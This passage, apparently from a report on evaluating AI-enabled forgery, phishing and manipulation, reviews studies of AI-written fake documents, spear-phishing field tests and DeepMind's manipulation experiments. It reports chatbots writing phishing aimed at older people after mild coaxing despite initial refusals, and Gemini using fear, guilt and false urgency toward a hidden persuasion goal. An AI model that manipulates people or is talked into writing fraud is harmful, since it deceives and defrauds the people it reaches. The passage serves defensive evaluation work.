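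Judges of equal ability can accept fabrications at very different rates. With a d′ of 1.10, a trusting manager who accepts 95% of genuine notices will accept about 71% of forged ones, while a suspicious manager who accepts only half the genuine notices will accept about 14%. Researchers call this *response bias* and often measure it with a second number, *c*. When *c* is defined as half the sum of the two z values, a positive *c* means a trusting judge.

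Tan and colleagues' results show that the acceptance rate for fakes can be misleading on its own. Participants were more suspicious of receipts than of photographs of damaged electronics. They accepted only 29.1% of the fake receipts, against 43.1% of the fake photographs, but they also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, against 31.2% of the real photographs. They were not detectably better at telling real receipts from fake ones, since d′ was about 0.52 for receipts and 0.66 for electronics, a difference well within the noise.

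Telling judges that fakes are present probably makes them more suspicious of everything. Judges objected far more often in Tan and colleagues' study, which gave this warning, than in Ren and colleagues' study, which did not. The studies also differ in many other ways, so the warning can't explain the whole gap. An evaluator can measure the warning's effect by giving it to a random half of the judges.

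Fakes are also much rarer at work than in a test. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 recall notices are forged, and that managers accept 80% of genuine notices and 40% of forged ones. They would catch 60 forgeries and wrongly reject 1,980 real notices, or 33 for every forgery caught. No company could work with that many false rejections, so its managers would start accepting more notices. If they accepted 99% of genuine notices and their d′ stayed at 1.10, they would accept about 89% of forged ones. Managers who accept 40% of forgeries in a test could therefore accept far more at work.

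### Appearance, consistency, fit and forensics

A manager might reject a forged notice about a kettle because the logo is blurred, the model number doesn't exist, the company doesn't make kettles, or the digital signature fails. Evaluators should score these weaknesses separately, since an AI model can fix one and leave the others.

The surface appearance of fabricated documents has improved quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed early examples from GPT-4o, including flight cancellations, bank transfers and medical notes, but these were hand-picked and not formally tested. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, to generate 600 images of notices, invoices, certificates, screenshots and similar items, and discarded any with illegible text or obvious flaws. Twenty university students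 then judged 100 of these mixed with 100 real images. Judging alone, they accepted 64.2% of the real images and 39.8% of the fakes as genuine, a d′ of about 0.62. A majority vote of five students did better, at about 0.94, but the individual result is more relevant to a manager who opens the post alone.

Vinogradov examined forensic authenticity by asking image models to create identity documents from scratch, place a blank template in a realistic scene, and change portraits and text. Documents made from scratch often had gibberish for text and looked too clean, and several models put bears on Californian driving licences. Even with a template to copy, the models smoothed out security patterns and garbled the tiny print. Vinogradov inspected the images as an expert who knew they were all fake, so the study didn't measure how many clerks would have accepted them.

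GPT Image 2 clearly no longer produces the gibberish. Yang and colleagues didn't examine holograms or printing methods, so their results don't contradict the forensic finding. That finding may not matter much for many targets, though. Vinogradov warns that a blurred or compressed photograph hides the details an examiner needs, and a recall notice sent by email has no hologram. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, argues that checks on fully generated documents should cover structure, meaning and whether the fields agree with each other.

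All 14 of the loan reviewers' well-founded objections concerned an account or taxpayer number that didn't match, and none was about how an edited field looked. The reviewers objected to 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 in which the researchers found no contradiction. The researchers had knowingly left the mismatches in. A more careful forger would have left fewer, although the reviewers might then have noticed something else.

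Consistency also includes procedure, such as whether the agency announces recalls by email. A judge who sees only the document can't check everything. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends matching the checks to the decision, and notes that the recipient of a notice can confirm it with the institution that issued it. The evaluator could record one verdict based on the document alone and another after the manager has searched the list of recalls. The difference would show how much the forgery's success depends on the manager not checking.

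Fit to the target is the hardest quality to judge, because only the target knows what they would find plausible. The best recent evidence is about spear phishing, fraudulent messages tailored to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) reports on 17,916 such emails that five language models wrote from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. None were sent. Instead, 70 online participants each rated three phishing emails and two ordinary ones on five-point scales. Half the participants saw AI-written phishing, drawn from a sample of 35 emails, and the other half saw real phishing from an industry database.

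The AI-written phishing emails scored 2.75 for suspicion and the real phishing emails 4.44. Ordinary office emails scored 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second, so participants found the AI-written phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. They also rated the examples as more realistic overall, at 4.17 against 3.77. AI-written emails tended to arouse less suspicion when they were more personalised or the sender seemed more credible (rank correlations of −0.49 and −0.44).

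These correlations fit the idea that tailoring makes readers less suspicious, but they don't prove it. The same people gave all the ratings, so an email that made a good general impression would score well on everything. More importantly, the participants weren't the people the emails addressed. They could see that a birthday message to Barbara looked personal, but only Barbara would know whether she had ever heard of the sender. The study also measured impressions rather than clicks. The comparison with real phishing may make the models look better than they are, since a database of reported phishing is likely to contain emails that somebody had already recognised as phishing. And a score of about 3 for harmless office mail suggests that asking people how suspicious an email is makes them more suspicious.

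### AI judges

Quality managers are expensive, and a model can write thousands of notices in an afternoon, so evaluators will want another model to judge them. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had three language models vote on all 17,916 emails, with no model judging its own. The models voted yes or no on eight qualities, such as persuasiveness and natural language. On a sample of 150 emails, the vote matched the consensus of two human annotators on 97.75% of the labels. But nearly all the labels were yes, and going by the full results, a judge that always said yes would have matched about 90%. Most of the errors were about the sender's credibility, which is among the most important qualities of a forged notice.

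AI judges are good at checks that people find tedious. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the totals on the generated receipts often didn't add up. The 30 human annotators were better at seeing visual flaws, but the best AI judges detected more fakes overall because they checked the arithmetic. That advantage may disappear as image models learn to copy figures correctly.

AI judges also differ widely in response bias. Grok 4 caught nearly all the fake receipts but also rejected 90.3% of the real ones, while Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. Yang and colleagues found a similar spread among 15 models. The table gives d′ values calculated from the published error rates. Only rows from the same test are comparable, because the documents differ between tests.

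| Test | Judge | Genuine accepted | Fabrications accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss | Online workers | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.06 |
| Tan and colleagues | Members of the public | 64.2% | 34.6% | 0.76 |
| Yang and colleagues | Students, judging alone | 64.2% | 39.8% | 0.62 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 11B | 20.4% | 13.7% | 0.27 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0% | 30.5% | 2.26 |

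Llama 3.2 accepted the smallest share of fabrications but was still a poor judge, because it rejected almost everything. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than the students, but most of the 15 models were not. When Yang and colleagues allowed at most 5% false alarms, the models caught an average of only 10.5% of the fakes. The models' explanations for accepting a fake mentioned its orderly layout or template 66.1% of the time.

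A model may be especially bad at judging its own work. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 forged documents in which GPT Image 2 classified its own fakes as genuine nearly 85% of the time. The four AI judges that Tan and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might hope. They were also less accurate when they expressed more confidence.

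A realism test is meant to predict what a quality manager would accept. An AI judge that checks every sum and reference number may be right more often than the manager and still be a poor substitute, because it rejects forgeries that would have fooled the manager. Tan and colleagues found that the errors of people and AI judges were largely unrelated. This makes it useful for a company to combine the two, but harder for an evaluator to use AI judges in place of people.

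AI judges can reasonably screen out drafts with wrong totals, mismatched numbers or missing sections before a manager reviews them. This screening selects the model's better work, so the evaluator should report it as elicitation. Before replacing managers with an AI judge, the evaluator should give both the same mixture of genuine and forged notices and check whether they accept the same ones. The evaluator should repeat this check whenever the forging model changes, because detection rates can vary widely between models. Tan and colleagues' AI judges caught about 98% of the fakes from one image generator and 6% of those from another.

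## Field tests of whether recipients act

A field test measures whether people act on a message. Researchers send it to recipients in their ordinary setting, among their other mail, and count how many take the target action. The recipients don't know which message is the test. In a realism test, by contrast, a quality manager who calls a forged notice genuine has only given an opinion, without having to stop a production line. Asking people to judge a message also makes them suspicious, and a field test avoids this.

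A field test measures the rate at which recipients act, which is *ab* + (1 − *a*)*d* in the notation of the expected-loss calculation. It can't separate the parts of that sum, because someone who acts may have believed the message or just been curious, and someone who does nothing may have recognized it as fake or never opened it. Phishing researchers have the most experience with such tests, and the action they measure is usually a click on a link.

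### A spear-phishing experiment with 101 people

One of the closest comparisons of AI with skilled human deceivers is *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published in a journal in February 2026. They recruited participants through campus flyers and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. They expected "targeted marketing emails", and learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

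An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o then searched the web for each person, usually reading two to five sources, and wrote a profile of their projects, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, while in 8% the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The search was easier because the sign-up answers gave the agent each person's university and subject. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on each profile.

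The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received a real spam email about a research workshop, which the researchers reworded until ordinary email programs stopped blocking it. The second group received an email the researchers wrote as phishing experts, using published advice on persuasion. The third received the AI emails exactly as the automated system produced them. For the fourth group, two of the researchers could correct the AI's work before the emails were sent. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, mostly by one or a few words, and the profile in 8% of cases.

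In the control group, 12% of people clicked, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the automated emails and 56% for the AI emails with human help. A 2024 preprint by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had already reported these rates, so the two papers should count as one experiment. The journal version has the same 101 participants but adds prices for using newer models, such as GPT-5, to screen incoming mail.

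Each group had only about 25 people. The 54% for automated emails is 14 clicks out of 26, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 71%. The interval for the control group, which received adapted spam, is 4% to 29%, so the personalised emails clearly did better. The measured difference between AI and experts is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so the AI could be considerably worse or better than the experts.

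The experts' email was also an odd benchmark. All its recipients got the same invitation to join a research project, whereas the AI wrote a separate email for each person. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting error also turned the rest of the message into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the error did attract clicks, the experts' 54% click rate is too high.

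Participants' explanations suggest that personalisation mattered. About 40% of the answers from the two AI groups cited it as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none for the control.

### What the emails cost

To estimate the saving, two of the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four people. Research and writing took them about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting each of the AI's emails took less than three minutes. The automated emails took no human time beyond running the system and cost about four cents each.

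Heiding and colleagues then estimated whether phishing pays. The expected revenue from one email is

> revenue = P(click) × P(payoff, given a click) × payoff

The experiment measured only the first factor, the click rate. For the payoff, the paper uses an industry estimate of $136. It has no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payoff, so it borrows conversion rates from online marketing, where the lowest industry rate is 0.6%, the median is 2.35% and the highest is 7.9%. At the median, an automated email earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. A phisher who spends a minute on each email then makes about $66 an hour after deducting the average US wage for their time, while an expert writing by hand loses $31 an hour. At the lowest conversion rate the AI user also loses money, $11 an hour, and at the highest they make $310 an hour. Profit therefore depends heavily on the conversion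 rate, which the experiment did not measure.

The calculation also disadvantages the human experts by counting half an hour for each email, although in the experiment they wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 24 recipients, half an hour is 75 seconds each, close to the AI's one minute. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a shared email would do worse with a larger and more varied audience.

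These savings hardly matter to someone forging a single recall notice, because an actor with a whole working day can spare 34 minutes. Heiding and colleagues concede that their economic case doesn't cover single, targeted emails meant to disrupt, such as the 2016 phishing email to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

### A larger test with smaller models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and are far behind current models. The largest field test of AI-personalised phishing published in 2026 is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues). It doesn't test the strongest current models either, because it was designed around small models that an attacker could run privately on one graphics card. The study sent emails to 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as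 part of the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only an email address, its system searched the web, built a profile and wrote a message, for about three cents per email.

For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen staff, spending at most seven minutes on each. Of the people who received the researcher's emails, 24.2% clicked, against 10.0% of those who received the system's. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them.

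Differences between the two studies would explain why this result conflicts with the 101-person experiment, in which AI matched the experts. The models in Braunschweig were weaker, and the human competitor tailored every email instead of sending everyone the same one. An evaluator's choice of model and human baseline can therefore make AI look equal to people or much worse.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compare aren't quite alike. The personalised emails went only to staff who had some information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had a public profile, and these people clicked more often, at about 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the human-written one. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the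 click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two.

More information didn't improve the tailoring, either. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of their personalised emails, half the rate of other staff. When the models had plenty of material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the concrete facts. People with long profiles may also be warier, although they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails. A forger using a weak model may therefore do no better with a long profile of the target than with a few well-chosen details.

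The university exempted the emails from its spam filter so that click rates would not depend on delivery. When the researchers tested 3,949 of the emails against the filter, it flagged one, so the chance of reaching the target was close to 1, at least for these emails.

A week before the first email, all staff received a message warning them of the phishing exercise. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the true effect is probably larger than the one measured, because the staff had been warned and previously trained, and the models were simple. Stronger models would probably widen the gap between personalised and generic emails, but the warning would have lowered the click rate for every kind of email and needn't have changed the ratio between their click rates.

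Researchers have tested some newer systems on people, but they did not observe real actions. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, many of them with AI voices, and found an overall compliance rate of 16.5%. The participants were answering a survey, so the calls couldn't put them under real pressure. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sent none of their emails because of ethical concerns. None of this work measured how often recipients in the field act on messages from a leading model of late 2026. The 54% probably understates what such a model could achieve, though people may have grown more suspicious since 2024.

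### Older volunteers and ordinary chatbots

In 2025, reporters for Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* asked six off-the-shelf consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Claude, to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six complied after mild coaxing or a simple pretext. Four also fabricated official notices, in the form of emails from the US tax agency and text messages from large banks. Refusals were inconsistent. Grok rejected one request but granted it a few minutes later in a new session, so an evaluator who asks only once learns little about a safeguard.

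The reporters generated several dozen emails with five of the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who led the 101-person experiment, then tested them on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three messages. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 108 (11%) clicked.

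The researchers sent 268 emails, so the rate per email was about 4.5%, which is the figure to compare with other phishing tests. Reuters quotes the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent in 2024. The chatbots' best emails did no better than those, though the two groups of recipients had little in common. The volunteers may also have been unusually careful, since they knew about the study and received several messages within a few days. The test had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show any uplift from AI.

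The Reuters test can't rank the chatbots either, as Reuters points out. Meta AI's emails drew eight of the 12 clicks and ChatGPT's drew none, but ChatGPT wrote only 33 of the emails, and zero clicks in 33 is compatible with a true click rate of 8%. The subject of the message probably mattered as well. Of the emails that worked, one offered a discount scheme and another a free coffee. Older people's responses to such offers are weak evidence about whether an official would obey a notice.

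The table gives the click rates from all three tests, with 95% intervals calculated from the published counts. The Braunschweig rates include only emails that arrived, which slightly raises the rate for the AI-personalised ones.

| Test | Message | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Heiding and colleagues | One email by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
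| Heiding and colleagues | Automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Heiding and colleagues | AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person | 79 of 1,918 | 4% | 3–5% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 4% | 3–5% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by a person | 24 of 99 | 24% | 17–34% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10% | 9–11% |
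| Heiding and Lermen | Chosen chatbot emails | 12 of 108 people | 11% | 6–18% |

AI-personalised emails drew clicks from 54% of people in one test and 10% in another. The tests differed in their models, recipients, advance warnings and recruitment methods, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the model. The share of people who act in one field test is a poor forecast for another setting. Comparisons between groups within a test are more trustworthy.

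### Letters to legislators

Field tests on officials are rarer. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether US state legislators would answer letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They then sent about 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

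Legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, the margin of error on the 1.9-point difference is roughly 0.8 points, so the difference is probably real and the headline slightly overstates the result. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but GPT-3's were up to four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of GPT-3's mistakes were easy to spot, such as writing as a single father named Rebecca, and a current model would rarely make them.

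Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign of credibility because a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message. That is reasonable, but an office may send a standard acknowledgement to almost anyone, and a reply doesn't show that the legislator read the letter or changed a vote because of it. Replies may be even weaker evidence today. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes congressional aides who use chatbots to write amendments and to help prepare questions for hearings. If offices also use them to answer mail, a reply may not show that any person found the letter credible.

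The students' letters weren't genuine either, since no constituent had written them. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of fabrication, and nobody knows how often the same legislators would have answered real letters on the same subjects. The result applies best to mass campaigns like the Californian emails about gas heaters. It provides little evidence about whether an official would obey a forged order.

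### From a click to a recall

Clicking a link takes a second, has no consequences that the person can see and needs nobody's permission, whereas stopping a production line, publishing a story or releasing a customer's data has visible consequences and often involves colleagues and lawyers. Even in ordinary fraud, a later check can undo the mistake, but a click test would still count the person as a victim. One of the California volunteers, a retired doctor of 85, told Reuters that he had once given his credit card details to a real scammer and that his bank had blocked the $200 charge.

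There is also no fixed ratio for converting click rates into rates of larger actions. If a forged notice must get past three people, and each independently accepts it with a probability of 50%, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. A better model that raises each probability to 70%, a 1.4-fold increase, raises the overall chance to 34%, a 2.7-fold increase. Telephoning the agency named on the notice lowers both chances, because the agency will deny having sent it however good it looks. If the company makes that call 99% of the time, the chances fall to about 0.13% and 0.34%. A click test with a single reader would miss the effects of both multiple reviewers and the call. In practice the three people's decisions aren't independent, since a lawyer who sees that the quality manager has already approved a notice may read it less carefully.

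A phisher can also succeed when most recipients don't click. If each employee has a 10% chance of clicking, an email to 20 of them will get at least one click 88% of the time, and one may be enough to break into a network. Someone forging a recall notice has to convince a particular manager, who may be the only person who can stop the line, so with the same 10% chance the forgery would usually fail.

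Some of the phishing evidence also applies to forged notices and leaks. It shows that a model can research a target and write something that gets a busy person to respond, with no human help and for a few cents. Any forged notice or leak must also get a response. But click rates provide almost no information about whether the target then does something expensive.

### Measuring the steps in between

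An evaluator can learn more by recording what recipients do between opening a message and taking the target action. Three outcomes seem especially useful. In an *escalation*, the recipient passes the message to someone with more authority. In a *request for verification*, the recipient asks someone to confirm it. In a *provisional halt*, the recipient takes a reversible step while waiting for the answer.

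| Outcome | Forged recall notice | Forged emergency data request |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The manager forwards it to the legal department | The clerk passes it to a supervisor |
| Request for verification | The manager phones the agency or replies to the email | The clerk phones the police force or replies to the email |
| Provisional halt | The line stops while someone checks | The company sets the data aside without sending it |
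| Irreversible action | The company recalls kettles from the shops | The company releases the data |

The seriousness of a provisional halt depends on what the forger wants. In the kettle example, the halt is already the target action, but a forger who wants a full recall needs the company to go further.

Requests for verification are the hardest to interpret. They show that the message was good enough to be worth checking, and they take up the recipient's time, but they are also how most forgeries fail. The evaluator should note whom the recipient asked, because a manager who replies to the email gives the forger another chance to persuade them, while one who phones the agency's switchboard will probably end the scheme. In the food-delivery hoax, Casey Newton asked the sender, and a better-prepared sender might have had an answer ready. A test would score that hoax as a complete failure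 if it counted only publication and ignored requests for verification.

Whether a recipient has taken the target action depends partly on the order of events. A manager who stops the line at 9.05 and phones the agency at 9.20 has taken it, but would not have if the call had come first. The test therefore has to record the time of each step and run until the process ends, which might take days for a newspaper.

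Recipients should also get some genuine notices, as in a realism test, to show whether company policy requires managers to send every notice to the legal department. A higher rate on an intermediate outcome, such as escalation, doesn't guarantee more harm. Suppose managers escalate 30 of 100 notices from an old model and 60 of 100 from a new one, but the lawyers phone the agency about every notice they see. An evaluator who reports only escalation would call the new model twice as dangerous, even though it doubled the lawyers' work without stopping any more lines.

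The Braunschweig study suggests a practical way to run such a test, since the researchers added their emails to training the university was already running. A manufacturer could include a forged recall notice in an emergency drill, with management's agreement but without telling the managers on duty when to expect it. Any order to stop the line would go to a colleague who knows about the drill, who would note the time and cancel the order before anything stopped. This would record the manager's decision without causing the $200,000 loss. But it would yield very few data points, because the first manager to phone the agency will warn the others.

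## Laboratory tests with consenting participants

In a laboratory test, participants can't warn one another because they work separately. They have agreed to take part in a study, so the evaluator can assign them to conditions at random, ask what they believe before and after, and repeat the test with hundreds of people. But they know that no real production line depends on them, so they may decide differently than they would at work.

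Google DeepMind ran one of the most thoroughly documented tests of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, or read a set of cards. Each study covered public policy, finance or health in one country. None involved forging a document. They are useful here because they measured both what people believed and what they then did, and because DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat them, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026).

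### From a belief to a bonus

The researchers recruited participants through crowd-work platforms. Each participant first gave their opinion as a number from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest turned over cards with short written arguments. Everyone gave their opinion again and then faced two decisions, one that committed them only in principle and one that put their bonus money at stake.

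| Subject | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Give up some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Ask to talk to a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus in the chosen split |
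| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Ask to talk to a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, and participants learned this in a debriefing at the end. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the campaign groups. This restriction was sensible for a study of conversation, but it prevented the kind of check that exposes most forgeries.

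Asking people to stake money is better than asking what they would do, but a stake doesn't always show that someone has made a mistake. In the finance task, the $1 could double, stay the same or fall by half, so investing it was a good bet unless the participant thought a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. The measure also counted money staked on any split the participant chose, even if the model had argued for a different one. A higher rate of investment may partly show that the conversation made people more confident.

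### Two kinds of steering

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. Under *explicit steering*, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, it was given no techniques and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The explicit condition is closer to a test of capability. The non-explicit condition is closer to a test of propensity, although the model was still instructed to persuade the participant.

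The cards each participant saw also favoured only one choice, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to a written case for the same conclusion.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as *strengthened* if a participant started neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured, and moved at least halfway from there to the end of the scale. A belief *flipped* if the participant started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. They compared each group with the card group using an odds ratio:

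> odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the share of people in the AI group with a given outcome and *p*₀ is the share in the card group. In the finance task, 65.1% of eligible people flipped under explicit steering and 35.2% did after reading cards. The odds are 1.87 and 0.54, so the odds ratio is 3.44. People under explicit steering were 1.85 times as likely to flip, though the odds ratio is easily misread as "3.44 times as likely".

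The table combines the three countries. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the last column compares explicit steering with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
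| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: sought adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
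| Health: sought adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Conversation changed opinions much more than it changed actions. On public policy, explicit steering raised the share of beliefs that flipped by about 18 percentage points over the cards, but donations rose by less than three points, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who measured only whether people believed a forged notice could overestimate how much it affects their actions.

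### Why the subject and the country mattered

The cards account for much of why the model looks most dangerous in finance and nearly harmless in health. Under explicit steering, 59% of participants strengthened their belief in the health task, compared with 49% in the finance task. The odds ratio for health is still close to 1 because the health cards worked almost as well as the model. The finance cards, by contrast, hardly worked at all. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed more to participants because they were written as focus group reviews, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views.

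Participants also rated the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, possibly because the model's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. The results can't separate an explanation based on these weaknesses from the one about the cards.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit themselves, both in principle and with money. So people in one country can seem harder to persuade than people in another without being less likely to act.

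These comparisons pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read cards, so they show that the countries responded differently to the whole exercise, but not that the model's advantage over the cards differed between countries. The materials also differed, as Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, none of which came up in the other two countries. An evaluator testing forged notices should still expect results from one country's officials to transfer poorly to another's, if only because agencies in different countries write to companies in different ways.

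### Counting tricks and counting successes

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, maligning another group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, and casting doubt on the person's perception. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

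With explicit steering, the model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses, but this made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. The model flipped 49% of beliefs with steering and 46% without it. The margin of error on that gap is about six points either way, so the extra manipulation may have flipped modestly more beliefs, but nowhere near three times as many.

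Explicit steering did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. The researchers didn't count cues in those conversations because they had validated their counting method only on policy, so the finding that cues and success aren't correlated rests mainly on the policy conversations.

Some cues may backfire. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who heard another group maligned were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

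Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier study with 610 participants, in which Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. The more frequent cues pointed to a higher risk, but DeepMind relied mainly on the results for beliefs and behaviour and concluded that the model was below its threshold for harmful manipulation. It reached the same conclusion about the next model in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), where the highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are a generation older than the one covered by Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

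Counting cues shows how a model behaves, and a developer can do it cheaply before release, but only an experiment with people can show whether the behaviour works. It would therefore be a mistake to measure the danger of a forged notice by counting its threats, deadlines and official-sounding phrases, because a quality manager might obey a notice that has none of them.

### How good was the judge of cues?

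Another language model acted as the judge and did the counting. To validate it, the researchers collected 5,401 annotations of 499 responses from the tested model. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, which two to five outside academics had labelled. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time.

Experts then labelled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with laypeople was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captured something more stable than lay opinion. They may be right, but 0.15 is barely better than chance, and the sample was small.

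The difference between the two kinds of steering is probably real, since the same judge scored both. The rates are less certain. If the judge flags 94% of responses with a cue and 5% of those without one, the true rates would be about 28% and 4%, and the lower rate would be half its published value.

### What the method leaves out

In these studies, the model persuaded participants directly. Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess the risk of people using models to produce manipulative or deceptive content for other kinds of influence campaign. Forged notices and leaks are content of this kind. They also tested only text, so the results don't cover fake letterheads or badges. King writes that DeepMind plans to study images, audio, video and agents next, and warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

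The participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas someone who reads a forged recall notice thinks a government agency wrote it. The eight cues don't include this borrowed authority, which may matter a great deal. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study with 120 participants, found that people were most vulnerable to cues based on authority and slowest to recover from them.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared leading models in several environments and found that their ranking in one task did not carry over to others. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the model that does best in conversation would also be best at forgery.

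### A proposal: the simulated inbox

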